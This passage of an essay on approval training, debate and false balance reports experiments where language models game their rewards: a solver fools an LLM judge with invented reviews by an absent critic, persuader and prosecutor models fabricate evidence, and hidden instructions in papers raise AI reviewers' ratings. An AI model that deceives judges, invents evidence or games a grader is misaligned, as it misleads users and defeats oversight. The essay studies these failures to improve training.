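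An opponent's effect also depends on what the opponent can prove. In the story task, a verified quotation could settle a dispute about what happened. Khan and colleagues warn that without a way to verify quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and a judge who had not read it could not tell. Their LLM judges sometimes believed unverified quotations even after being warned not to trust them. In the screening problem there is nothing to quote, but an opponent can set out the count of 1,000 people, which the judge can check without taking either side's word.

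### What the instructions put into a transcript

When a debater never concedes anything, this may only reflect what the researchers asked for, rather than how language models generally argue. Khan and colleagues found that when their models were told to defend a wrong answer, they often abandoned the claim or pointed out the errors they had introduced to reach it. The researchers find this unsurprising because they think training on human feedback encourages honesty.

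Giving up makes the judge's task trivial and the measured accuracy too high. Suppose that the debater with the wrong answer gives up in a share c of debates, that the judge is always right in those, and that the judge is right in a share a of the rest:

measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

If a judge is right 70% of the time when a model keeps defending the wrong answer, and always right when the model concedes, then a model that concedes in 20% of debates raises measured accuracy to 76%, although the judge is no better at rejecting a wrong answer that is defended throughout. Khan and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the wrong answer was plausible enough to defend, and adjusted their prompts to make models give up less often. They did not judge the prompts by how often judges found the truth, because prompts that led debaters to concede would have scored higher.

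After the researchers reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt, the consultant conceded on an additional 3% of all questions. Some prompt changes that worked with Claude models did not work with GPT models. The researchers also advise against telling a model that its answer is wrong or that it should deceive, because this makes it more likely to give up. A count of concessions in these transcripts would therefore reflect the prompts as well as the models.

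The prompts also shape how debaters criticize their opponents. Khan and colleagues told debaters to point out when an opponent offered no direct quotations, and in one preparatory experiment they tried a prompt designed to produce more conflict. A debater who complains about an opponent's lack of evidence may just be following these instructions. The essays that Kim and colleagues collected in their basic condition are better evidence of how models treat the other side by default, since that prompt gave no instructions about it.

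Assigning the answer also differs from ordinary use, in which a model defends its own answer, as it did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. A model defending its own mistake has not been told to ignore the truth and may not identify the decisive objection as decisive. It might raise that objection openly and give a reply it has no reason to doubt. A consultant who has read the story and been assigned the wrong answer is more likely to know which objection to avoid.

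Selection also shapes the arguments. Before an argument entered a debate, the preference model chose it over 15 other versions. The preference model could not see the opponent's real argument for that round, because the opponent was writing at the same time. It saw a placeholder in which the opponent only claimed to have the best answer. It therefore chose the version that looked strongest against an opponent who added nothing new. In debate, the real opponent could respond only after that choice, and in consultancy there was no opponent to respond.

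In one printed example, the debater had to argue that a narrator doesn't see Gorb, a man who claims to come from another planet, as a hero. One version of the argument listed the narrator's suspicions and blunt refusals. Another quoted the narrator as admitting that he could "appreciate his cleverness intellectually", then argued that he never expresses the admiration that "hero" would require. This second version comes close to a preemptive rebuttal, since it includes a remark that might help the other side and explains why it isn't enough.

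The preference model gave the first version a 99.98% chance of winning and the second, which included the rebuttal, about 95%. The two versions also differed in their quotations and wording, so one pair is not enough to tell why the second scored lower. Both estimates are very high because the placeholder opponent offered no evidence. To find out whether this kind of selection favours rebuttals, researchers would have to compare many versions that differed only in how they treated the objection.

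## Does training for approval teach models to answer objections in advance?

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by choosing the best of 16 arguments, without changing the model that wrote them. Reinforcement learning does change the model, so if raters prefer answers that deal with objections, training should make those answers more common.

But rebuttals could also become more common without being rewarded themselves. The prompt might elicit them, or they might accompany something else that raters like, such as length or a confident tone. Counting rebuttals before and after training is therefore not enough to show that approval of rebuttals caused the increase.

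### A persuader that lists objections first

Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained two small language models to persuade another model, and found that the trained models made more preemptive rebuttals than before. The persuaders were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion parameters each, and they argued for claims on controversial topics. The researchers prompted the listener to disagree at first, and the persuader and listener then took three turns each.

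Before each turn, the persuader lists reasons to oppose its own claim, and three of these counterclaims go into its prompt. Under the prompt's instructions, the persuader must not accept the counterclaims but may refute them. A separate classifier uses the conversation to estimate how much the listener agrees with each counterclaim. In an example about the costs of having a US vice president, the estimate was 8/8 for the counterclaim that the vice president supports the president in executive duties, but only 4/8 for the one about the tie-breaking vote in the Senate. The classifier picks the correct level of agreement out of five about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

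The reward depends on how the listener's attitude changes. After each of the listener's replies, the researchers ask it to rate both the claim and its opposite from 0 to 4, because models sometimes agree with both:

agreement = 0.5 + (rating of the claim − rating of its opposite) / 8

If agreement rises, the persuader earns the share of the remaining distance that it has covered:

reward = (agreement after − agreement before) / (1 − agreement before)

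A listener who rates the claim 1 and its opposite 3 has an agreement score of 0.25. If both ratings move to 2, agreement rises to 0.50 and the persuader receives a reward of 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. Smaller terms in the reward favour the right format and penalise repetition and excessive length. No term measures rebuttals, so answering an objection increases the reward only if the listener then agrees more.

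Han and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the strategies in the persuader's arguments. The trained Qwen model used preemptive rebuttal, concession and appeals to common ground more often than the untrained one, and relied less on rhetoric and social pressure.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the untrained model also lacked the list of counterclaims. A model that receives three objections and permission to refute them will probably write more rebuttals even without training. Han and colleagues also gave the list and the attitude estimates to untrained models, which made the small Qwen model no more persuasive, but their strategy counts don't cover that version or a model trained with the same reward and no counterclaims.

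The labels also mean something different from the terms used so far. "Concession" here means getting the listener to accept a mild point before moving on to a more controversial one, so the listener is the one who concedes. The printed example of a preemptive rebuttal begins by granting that the other speaker's arguments are valid, so it replies to something already said. Some of the increase may therefore be in ordinary rebuttals rather than preemptive ones.

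### When listing objections made persuasion worse

The trained persuader became more persuasive. The table shows how many percentage points the listener's agreement rose over a conversation between the Qwen persuader and the listener it had trained with. The topics came from a set published by Anthropic, Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and the args.me collection of online debates.

| Qwen persuader | ChangeMyView | Anthropic | args.me |
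|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.75 | 5.66 | 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 17.42 | 12.92 | 13.77 |
| With counterclaims but no attitude estimates | 15.57 | 9.55 | 10.45 |
| With counterclaims and attitude estimates | 23.01 | 15.82 | 18.75 |

The third row casts some doubt on the idea that anticipating objections is what persuades. A persuader trained with only the list of counterclaims did worse on all three sets than one trained without any list. Han and colleagues present this version as evidence that the attitude estimates matter, but they compare it with the untrained model, which makes it look like an improvement.

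Arguments were limited to 200 tokens, so a persuader without information about the listener's objections may have wasted space on ones the listener didn't hold. That would fit the experiments by Hass and Linder and by Weston, in which raising objections worked better with people who already had them in mind. This is a conjecture, though, and a second training run might narrow the gap. The scores average three rounds of evaluation, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

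The full method beat plain reinforcement learning in 13 of 18 comparisons across two persuaders, three listeners and three sets of topics. The average gain rose from 14.60 to 17.48 points for Qwen and from 21.76 to 24.35 for Llama. With a Llama listener, however, the Qwen persuader did worse on all three sets than with plain reinforcement learning, so part of what it learned seems to work only on the listener it trained with.

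All the listeners were models. Han and colleagues had human experts read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final attitude, and the experts matched the listener's own report 78% of the time. This suggests that people can tell when a model has been persuaded, but it doesn't show that the same arguments would persuade people. The persuader may have learned to answer the objections a listener cares about, but the topics had no right answer, so nobody could measure whether those answers hid an error.

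### A solver that writes its own reviews

Math problems have known answers, so researchers can check whether the solutions a judge approves are correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used such problems to study reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward. They trained a solver of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

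The solver reasons in private and then writes a visible answer. In the basic version of the experiment, the judge reads only that answer and votes eight times on whether the final result is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so six out of eight gives 0.75. The researchers used the answer key for measurement but not to set this reward.

To measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the key, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to correctness:

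correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose the solver gets 70 out of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The correlation is then 0.52. If the solver learns to sound more convincing, the judge might accept 68 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. The average reward would then rise from 0.70 to 0.93, although the solver is no better at mathematics, and the correlation would fall to 0.25.

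During training, the reward kept rising while the correlation fell steadily. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A solver trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues also read the answers and found that the solver had come to rely on shortcuts and authoritative language, and sometimes declared a problem flawed. It wrote comments as the judge or as a critic called Bob, although no critic took part. About 90% of answers contained this impersonation 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%.

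### Why 128 letter orders should have been 704

One printed example answers a problem in which a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in the order 1 to 9. Whenever there is time, the secretary types the letter on top. At lunch the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. In how many different orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch?

Since letter 8 is done, letters 1 to 7 have arrived too, and any of them may still be on the pile. The solver correctly counts 2⁷ = 128 possible piles. It then assumes that letter 9 arrives next and that the secretary types it first after lunch. Each pile would then give exactly one order, so the solver answers 128.

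Letter 9 is less predictable than that. The secretary may have typed it before lunch, or it may arrive in the afternoon when some of the other letters are already done. If k of the letters 1 to 7 remain, the secretary must type them from the highest number to the lowest. Letter 9 can come before, between or after them, which gives k + 1 places, or it can be absent. That makes k + 2 possible orders. There are C(7,k) ways to choose which k letters remain, so the total, adding up over k from 0 to 7, is

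Σ C(7,k)(k + 2) = Σ k × C(7,k) + 2 × Σ C(7,k) = 448 + 256 = 704

The solver counted only the 128 orders that begin with letter 9. It missed another 128 in which letter 9 is already done, and 448 in which at least one other letter comes before it.

After reaching 128, the solver writes a numbered review in Bob's name. Bob agrees with each step, including the faulty one: "Correct, after 8, 9 is added, then emptied." The solver concludes that "Bob can't find flaws", then writes what the judge might think, calls the logic clean, and predicts an easy win.

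The decisive objection is that letter 9 need not come first, which a real critic could have said in one sentence. The imaginary critic raises no objection, so this is not strictly a preemptive rebuttal. It gives the judge the reassuring result of a review without the content. The remark about mixed-up laboratory samples at least named a possible error.

The judge accepted the answer of 128, although its own verdict contained evidence against it. The verdict retells the solution step by step, but at one point it has the secretary type letter 9 last, whereas the solver had put it first. Both orders are possible, which is why 128 is too low.

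### Did the imaginary critic earn the reward?

Kenton and colleagues attribute this mistake to the shortcut and the confident tone. Bob's approval may not have been the reason for the judge's, since the printed verdict never mentions Bob and the judge was told that he was not present in the transcript. They report that the impersonation was associated with high rewards for wrong answers, which does not establish that it caused them.

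The solver gets the idea of Bob from the standard prompt, which tells it to prepare for adversarial review by an opponent called Bob, who will look for any error in its reasoning. The paper gives no separate prompt for solvers without a critic. A solver that writes down what Bob might say is doing roughly what the prompt asked, even if the Bob it imagines is very easy to convince.

The prompt explains the name and the idea better than it explains why the impersonation grew. The prompt stayed the same during training, while Kenton and colleagues say the impersonation developed. Solvers trained with a real critic had the same standard prompt but did not show this behaviour late in training.

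The text could also be planning notes that belonged in the private reasoning and ended up in the visible answer. Much of the letter answer reads that way. It is written in fragments, and the solver marks its prompt's requirements as done: "my reasoning has to be exceptionally legible (done) and robust (done)". It then says several times that it wants to be rewarded, which a solver trying to win the judge's trust would be unlikely to tell the judge.

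Training can still reinforce leaked text, however. The judge votes on a whole answer, and the update makes everything in a successful answer more likely, including sentences that had no effect on the vote. If the imaginary reviews made no difference, their frequency should mostly have drifted at random, so a rate close to 100% hints that they helped somehow. They may have persuaded the judge, given the solver more room to check its work before stating a result, or simply accompanied a confident style that persuaded the judge.

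Researchers could test this by deleting the imaginary reviews by Bob and the judge from finished answers and asking the real judge to vote again. If only the wrong answers lost votes, the reviews would have been hiding errors. Kenton and colleagues don't report such a test.

In the same study, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the course of training, and its evaluations became more superficial. The judge itself never changed, so something in the answers it read must have led it to check less. The imaginary reviews are an obvious candidate, but the solver's tone and use of shortcuts had also changed.

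The habit would also have been a poor warning sign. The solver reviewed itself in almost every answer, including correct ones, so Bob's approval gave no information about which answers were correct.

### Training with a real critic

In the debate version, a critic reads the visible answer and writes a short critique, and the judge reads both before voting. The same model acts as solver and critic under different prompts and is trained in both roles. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. If an answer falsely claimed that Bob, the critic, had found no flaws, the judge would read Bob's actual critique right after it.

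With the critic, the judge's correlation with the answer key stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak instead of declining. The peak was also slightly higher, as the share of the gap recovered shows:

(accuracy with critic − accuracy without) / (accuracy with answer key − accuracy without) = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised peak accuracy. They warn that this estimate is too high because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. They consider the stability more important than the two extra percentage points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't know when to stop training.

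The solver trained with a critic may have been more stable partly because it trained more slowly. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver's answers, which might have delayed the bad habits. Slower training is probably not the whole explanation, because this solver's accuracy had passed the other solver's best level and flattened out by about 40% of the way through training. A run without a critic at the same lower learning rate would help settle this.

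The critics were not reliably honest. Early in training they often conceded that an answer was right, but later they rarely did. Some pointed to steps the solver had really skipped, while others quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and an alternative told it to present the strongest case against them. After training, both prompts produced the same behaviour because the reward influenced the critics more than the prompt did.

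The same was true when the researchers told the solver to give a wrong answer and hide a subtle mistake in its reasoning. It obeyed at first, and once said in its answer that it was supposed to be wrong. With training, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of solvers that never received the instruction. Training for approval evidently leads to correct answers as long as solving the problem is the easiest way to win votes. In the version without a critic, the solver learned to ignore the instruction and later began to exploit the judge.

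A critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the judge favoured longer critiques, so critiques kept growing until the critic won on almost every problem. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that without some restriction like this, debate training will normally produce a model that has learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

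Under debate, the solver sometimes gave valid answers to objections in advance. In one problem, three expressions involving x had to form a geometric sequence. The solver's method might have failed if the first expression was zero, so it checked that case separately. The terms came to 0, 1 and 2/3, which is not a geometric sequence, so the solver ruled the case out. The critic called this check contradictory, but the judge redid the calculation and sided with the solver. The judge could verify the check, unlike the imaginary Bob's approval. A single transcript cannot show whether the threat of criticism made such checks more common.

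### Rewarding the reply itself

Kenton and colleagues also tried a version in which the solver replies to the critique before the judge votes, and earns the same reward for the reply as for the answer. This was the closest they came to rewarding a model directly for rebuttals, although the objection comes from an opponent.

Letting the solver reply to the critique did not help the standard judge, but it did help a weakened judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge's verdicts held up best when the solver could reply, less well with a critique alone, and worst with neither. Its accuracy followed the same order, and with the reply it nearly matched the standard judge's accuracy with a critique alone.

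In its replies, the solver learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem. Rewarding rebuttals therefore taught an aggressive style, but it still improved the verdicts, probably because many of the critic's objections were false and needed an answer. In one example, the critic named no error and only urged the judge to look hard at a derivative. The solver correctly replied that the derivative was standard and contained no error, and the judge accepted the solver's answer, which was correct.

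The situation is different when a model dismisses objections to its own wrong answer, because the best objection is then sound. The experiment's reported results do not include a separate figure for how often a reply persuaded the judge to ignore a sound critique.

Other results suggest why habits of persuasion may be easy to learn. When the researchers cut the training data to a fifth, the solver trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised, while a solver trained on the judge's approval showed a smaller gap. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill depends more on the particular problem. Making up a review takes no knowledge of the problem, so the habit should carry over easily to new problems, just as writing long answers did in Yue and Vance's experiments.

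Having the judge compare two solutions, as raters do in ordinary training on human preferences, did not help. In a preliminary run, the solver learned to exploit this setup faster because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Kenton and colleagues cite the disputed 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues for the finding that training on human approval can favour answers that are convincing but factually flawed. This finding does not show whether the answers were convincing partly because they answered objections in advance.

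Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how models persuade in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and may use only a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror and states the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in that probability after three rounds, plus a small amount for correct formatting.

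When the juror started at 0.1, training increased the average rise from 0.49 to 0.86 for a prosecutor with 4 billion parameters, and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, and invented evidence increased from about one claim per game to more than six. The habit carried over to two games that the prosecutors had not trained on, one about selling a house and one about giving nutritional advice.

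The model that played the juror also checked each game for 42 strategies, 11 of which the researchers counted as misaligned. The 11 don't include a separate category for false answers to objections. Such an answer would probably count as misrepresentation if it distorted evidence and as false information if it invented evidence. The rise in these two categories may therefore include false answers to objections, but the results don't show how many.

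One of their examples seems to show an objection being answered in advance. Francis Smith was accused of murdering Thomas Millwood in Hammersmith in January 1804, when rumours of a ghost were spreading in the area. According to the evidence, a relative had warned Millwood about his white clothes. The obvious defence is that Smith mistook him for the ghost. The prosecutor says in its opening message that mistaken identity "does not hold up". It later adds that nobody reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing, which the researchers list as a fabrication.

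This is a preemptive rebuttal supported by an invented fact. It shows that a model can produce one in a game that rewards it only for being believed, but a single example can't show that the reward made such rebuttals more common.

Wei and colleagues did more than the other studies to separate the strategies that were rewarded from those that merely appeared. Across 8,800 games, they measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, after removing average differences between trials and between versions of the prompt and model. Misrepresentation, coercive pressure to change belief, and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with convincing the juror, and they were also the ones that training had increased most. Logical appeals were associated with convincing the juror too, and the reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest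 strategies.

These are still correlations, since a prosecutor may use several strategies at once. But if researchers applied the method to a strategy defined as falsely answering a sound objection, it would show whether that strategy correlates with approval.

However, rewarding a model for being believed need not favour rebuttals. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also train models to shift a listener's stance, but they treat persuasion as a choice of what to reveal, and note that revealing some of the information is often more effective than revealing all or none of it. A model that omits the decisive objection gets the same reward as one that answers it falsely, if the listener ends up equally convinced. Training might therefore teach models to withhold evidence instead, as Khan and colleagues' consultants often did.

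A model can make more false claims without having learned to lie. Wei and colleagues showed the prosecutor models claims that they or their earlier versions had invented, and asked whether each was true. Later versions accepted more of the same claims as real evidence. The models also made more mistakes when asked during a trial than outside one. A model trained in this way might answer a sound objection with a falsehood that it no longer recognises as false.

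Training the prosecutors to recognise fabrications raised their accuracy to almost 100%, but they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Listing forbidden strategies in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. In some cases the model acknowledged the rules in its private reasoning and then broke them in its argument.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy worked better. It cut the number of these strategies per game by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger, although the prosecutors' persuasiveness then improved much less. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. A false reply to a sound objection is a distortion, and the penalty would apply only if the model that labels the strategies detected that the reply was false.

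## When does a balanced-looking answer mislead?

An answer that presents two sides of a question can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, because readers also draw conclusions from how much space and respect each side gets. This differs from a prosecutor that invents evidence, whose false claims a grader can check against the record.

When experts are divided, an answer that gives the best case for each view and declines to choose describes their opinion correctly. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used the votes of a panel of leading American economists. On whether a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 38% agreed, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain.

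Among the panel's economists, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. An answer that describes economists as split on this and quotes one from each side presents a settled question as open. So does the claim that there are two reasonable views of the positive test.

An answer can also fix its verdict by giving one side only weak arguments:

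> "Some people think 90% is too high, since laboratories can mix up samples and no test is perfect. Others point out that this test detects 90% of cases. On balance, 90% is right."

The answer presents two sides but omits the rarity of the disease from both. It makes the stronger side look weak, unlike the carbon tax answer, which makes the weaker side look stronger than it is.

### Two comments beside the full count

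In three of Koehler's experiments, people estimated the overall scores, from 0 to 100, that ten unnamed films had received on a review site. Critics had liked five of the films and were divided or lukewarm about the other five. Everyone saw how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed and negative. One group also read two excerpts, one from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative, and knew that Koehler had picked them for that reason.

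The group that read these excerpts distinguished less sharply between the good films and the mediocre ones. The differences were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, and the largest came from the experiment in which people had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. The effect was small in points on the site's scale. In the first experiment, people who read the excerpts put the good films 34.3 points above the mediocre ones, compared with 35.4 points for people who saw only the counts. The exact sizes are uncertain because Koehler excluded people who barely separated the two kinds of film, and that separation is close to the outcome he was measuring.

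For a fourth experiment, Koehler analysed answers from 393 people, each of whom saw one economic statement and the panel's votes on it. Some also read two comments, one from an economist who agreed with the statement and one from an economist who disagreed. One question was how likely two randomly chosen panel members were to share an opinion. The votes determine the answer:

P(same opinion) = (share who agree)² + (share who are uncertain)² + (share who disagree)²

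This gives about 87% for carbon taxes and 35% for the minimum wage. Yet the comments narrowed the difference people saw between settled and divided questions. On a combined measure, perceived agreement fell clearly for settled questions and hardly changed for divided ones. People who read the comments were also less likely to think economists agreed enough on the settled questions to guide government policy. Showing the votes before rather than after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

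These readers had every number they needed, as in the screening problem. But Koehler asked them what experts believed, not whether to approve or reject an answer, so the study is only indirect evidence about raters. The readers also became worse at telling cases apart rather than more lenient in general.

Koehler offers several explanations. People may not discount a comment enough even when they know it was chosen for being unusual. Two opposing comments may suggest an even split, or their conflict may leave people generally uncertain. His experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The failure to discount would resemble the mistake of a rater who treats objections chosen by a persuader as if an honest reporter had chosen them.

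### Does stating the weight of evidence repair the damage?

One proposed remedy in journalism is weight-of-evidence reporting, which means telling readers where most of the evidence or expert opinion lies. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that it can reduce the uncertainty readers perceive in claims with lopsided support.

Later results were more encouraging. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes three experiments on climate change by Imundo and Rapp. Reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when the mainstream view was presented with it and whether or not the contrarian view came from an expert. Estimates did not drop among people who then read a weight-of-evidence statement, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus. In *Neutralizing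 misinformation through inoculation*, a message about the scientific consensus also cancelled the effect of falsely balanced coverage on perceived consensus.

These results can be consistent with Koehler's. His readers saw exact counts and the comments still affected them, but his comparison group saw the counts too. Suppose people believe 70% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming, and a falsely balanced article lowers their estimate to 60%. Stating the true figure might then raise the estimate to 90% among people who haven't read the article and 85% among those who have. In this invented example, the article's readers end up above their original 70% but still five points below people who didn't read it.

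*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* found that consensus messages reduced misperceptions even if every answer at or near 97%, the figure people had read, is assumed to come from memory or a wish to please the researchers. But misinformation can still lower perceived consensus after people have read the correct figure. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* describes a reanalysis of an experiment with 207 people in which misinformation about a petition by dissenting scientists had this effect.

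Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two less explicit remedies in three experiments with 887 participants, mostly students. They watched a staged television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease, with either three advocates of vaccination and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. Outnumbering the deniers did not reliably protect participants from the influence of the deniers' messages, even when all the guests spoke.

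A written warning about false balance worked better, although viewers weren't told whether the programme they were about to see had this problem. In both experiments that used the warning, it reduced the damage to viewers' confidence in the vaccine and to their intention to get it, but its effect on their general attitude to vaccination was reliable in only one. An advocate's rebuttal of the denier helped more, explaining 11% and 15% of the otherwise unexplained variation in confidence changes, compared with 2–3% for the warning.

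A developer could easily give raters a similar warning. But in all of these discussions, the scientific consensus supported one side, so the experiments can't show whether the warning made viewers better at recognising false balance or would have made them distrust a fair debate too. Research on the *Bad News* game has the same problem.

### Do balanced experts seem more trustworthy?

False balance could also help a wrong answer by making its author look fair. In *Conflicting evidence or conflicting opinions?*, Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (2017) had 150 university students read a discussion between two experts about children's use of computers. Students found the experts more trustworthy if the version they read had both experts giving arguments for and against, rather than each arguing for one side only. Since the study varied how the arguments were divided between the experts, the added trust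 probably came from each expert's apparent fairness rather than from extra information.

That trust may have been deserved, because the question has real arguments on both sides. A model that describes two views of the positive test could gain the same trust without deserving it.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* compared persuasive messages with balanced ones in two experiments in the United Kingdom. The first involved 2,928 adults, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. The balanced messages gave both risks and benefits, disclosed uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and corrected misconceptions in advance. Readers trusted them no less than the persuasive messages. The balanced messages combined all these features, so the result doesn't show how the advance corrections alone affected trust.

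The form of the uncertainty may matter too. These messages expressed it mainly as numerical ranges. Some experiments that presented conflicting information instead found that the conflict made a message or its source less credible. So a balanced tone doesn't always win trust, but using one seems to carry little risk for a model.

### Scoring answers for acknowledging the other side

A grader can reward balance directly by giving credit for counterarguments. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation that includes such a measure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave six language models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The prompts in each pair approached the same topic from opposing political positions, for instance by asking for a persuasive essay on each side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the responses.

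The main score, even-handedness, compares the two responses in a pair. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other scores low. A separate score, for opposing perspectives, is the percentage of responses that show signs of acknowledging both sides, such as "however" and "although" statements. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 46%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 35%, Grok 4 34% and Llama 4 31%. Anthropic interprets a higher percentage as showing that a model considers counterarguments more often.

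Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, show that the judge scores hedging from 1 to 5, and that hedging includes opposing arguments but also caveats and statements of uncertainty. The judge gives a 1 to a clear, confident argument and a 5 to a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out. Only a 4 or 5 counts as acknowledging opposing perspectives.

An answer that states the strongest objection in one sentence, refutes it soundly and keeps a clear position would probably get a 2 or 3 on this scale, and so would not count. One that keeps repeating that experts differ and every case is unique could get a 4 without naming any objection. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the evaluation covers how well a chatbot engages with opposing perspectives, but this scale doesn't measure that.

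The even-handedness score comes closer, because it would penalise a model that argued well for one political side and feebly for the other. But when the evidence favours one side, the score could reward a model for making both sides equally convincing. If one prompt asks for evidence that a carbon tax is the cheaper policy and its partner asks for evidence that it isn't, two equally convincing responses would misrepresent what economists know. The rubric does list accuracy as a consideration for explanations and analyses, but for arguments and opinions it lists evidence and persuasiveness.

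Judges also disagree more about hedging than about even-handedness. The scores that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the models had a correlation of 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.76 for opposing perspectives, the measure of hedging. To bring Claude's verdicts on hedging into line with GPT-5's, Anthropic lowered the probability threshold for counting a response as hedged from 0.5 to 0.1, which suggests that GPT-5 detects hedging much more readily. Even perfect agreement would show only that the judges apply the scale consistently.

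Anthropic's list of caveats covers the focus on American politics, the choice of judge and the lack of an agreed definition of bias, but not models that score higher by adding empty qualifications. Anthropic presents the scores as a measurement, and training would encourage empty qualifications only if a developer used the scores as a reward or to select models.

Anthropic rewards some related behaviour in what it calls character training, where reinforcement learning favours responses that fit chosen traits, such as trying to "understand and explain different perspectives with nuance". Another trait is to avoid strong stances only on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. A reward that applied this limit would not favour the answer that gives two views of the positive test, but in practice this would depend on whether the judge could tell that the question has only one answer.

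### When authors list their own weaknesses

Scientists often disclose a study's limitations in the paper itself, and some conferences encourage this. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such disclosures influence language models that review papers. They compared the limitations disclosed in 500 papers with the weaknesses listed in human and model reviews. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with the disclosed limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. Three other models also repeated the disclosed limitations more than human reviewers did.

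In one example, a paper on training language models listed four limitations: it relied on a single main benchmark, did not test the largest models, used fixed settings and had no full explanation for why its method worked. The model's review listed all four as weaknesses. Ye and colleagues warn that authors could disclose only problems that are trivial or easy to fix, then have replies ready when the reviewer raises them.

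The warning is plausible, but the experiment measured overlap, not its effect on scores. The researchers didn't test whether adding minor limitations to a paper changes its reviews. Disclosed limitations might have lowered the papers' scores, and some may have been the most important weaknesses. To test whether disclosure hides other faults, researchers could plant a serious error in each paper, list minor limitations in half the copies, and compare how often reviewers find the error with and without the list.

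When Ye and colleagues hid text in the papers telling the model to praise the work and treat its faults as minor, the average rating rose from 5.3 to 8.0 out of 10. But hidden instructions are a different kind of attack from openly admitting limitations, so this result is weak evidence of how a limitations section affects ratings.

Even without any manipulation, the model's reviews were falsely balanced. They tended to list strengths and weaknesses in a similar tone whatever the quality of the paper, and on average they corresponded to a borderline score. An LLM judge with this habit might fail to separate good answers from bad ones even if it noticed the right objections.

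### What a grader would have to check

Penalising answers for acknowledging the other side would be a poor response. Economists are divided on the minimum wage, and an answer that hid this would be less accurate. A paper that admits its limits helps readers decide how far to rely on it. Leaving things out can also mislead, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* gives the omission of key information or perspectives as an example of manipulation by a chatbot. A model that lost reward whenever it mentioned objections would learn to write one-sided defences.

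The philosopher Mikkel Gerken (2020), writing mainly about science reporting, describes a tension between two ideals of journalism: presenting diverse viewpoints in a balanced way and presenting the most reliably based hypothesis. A grader that checks only whether opposing views are present rewards the first ideal and ignores the second. To account for both, it would also have to check whether the strongest objection appears and whether the weight the answer gives each side fits the evidence.

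| Answer | Mentions both sides | Includes the strongest objection | Gives each side a fitting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
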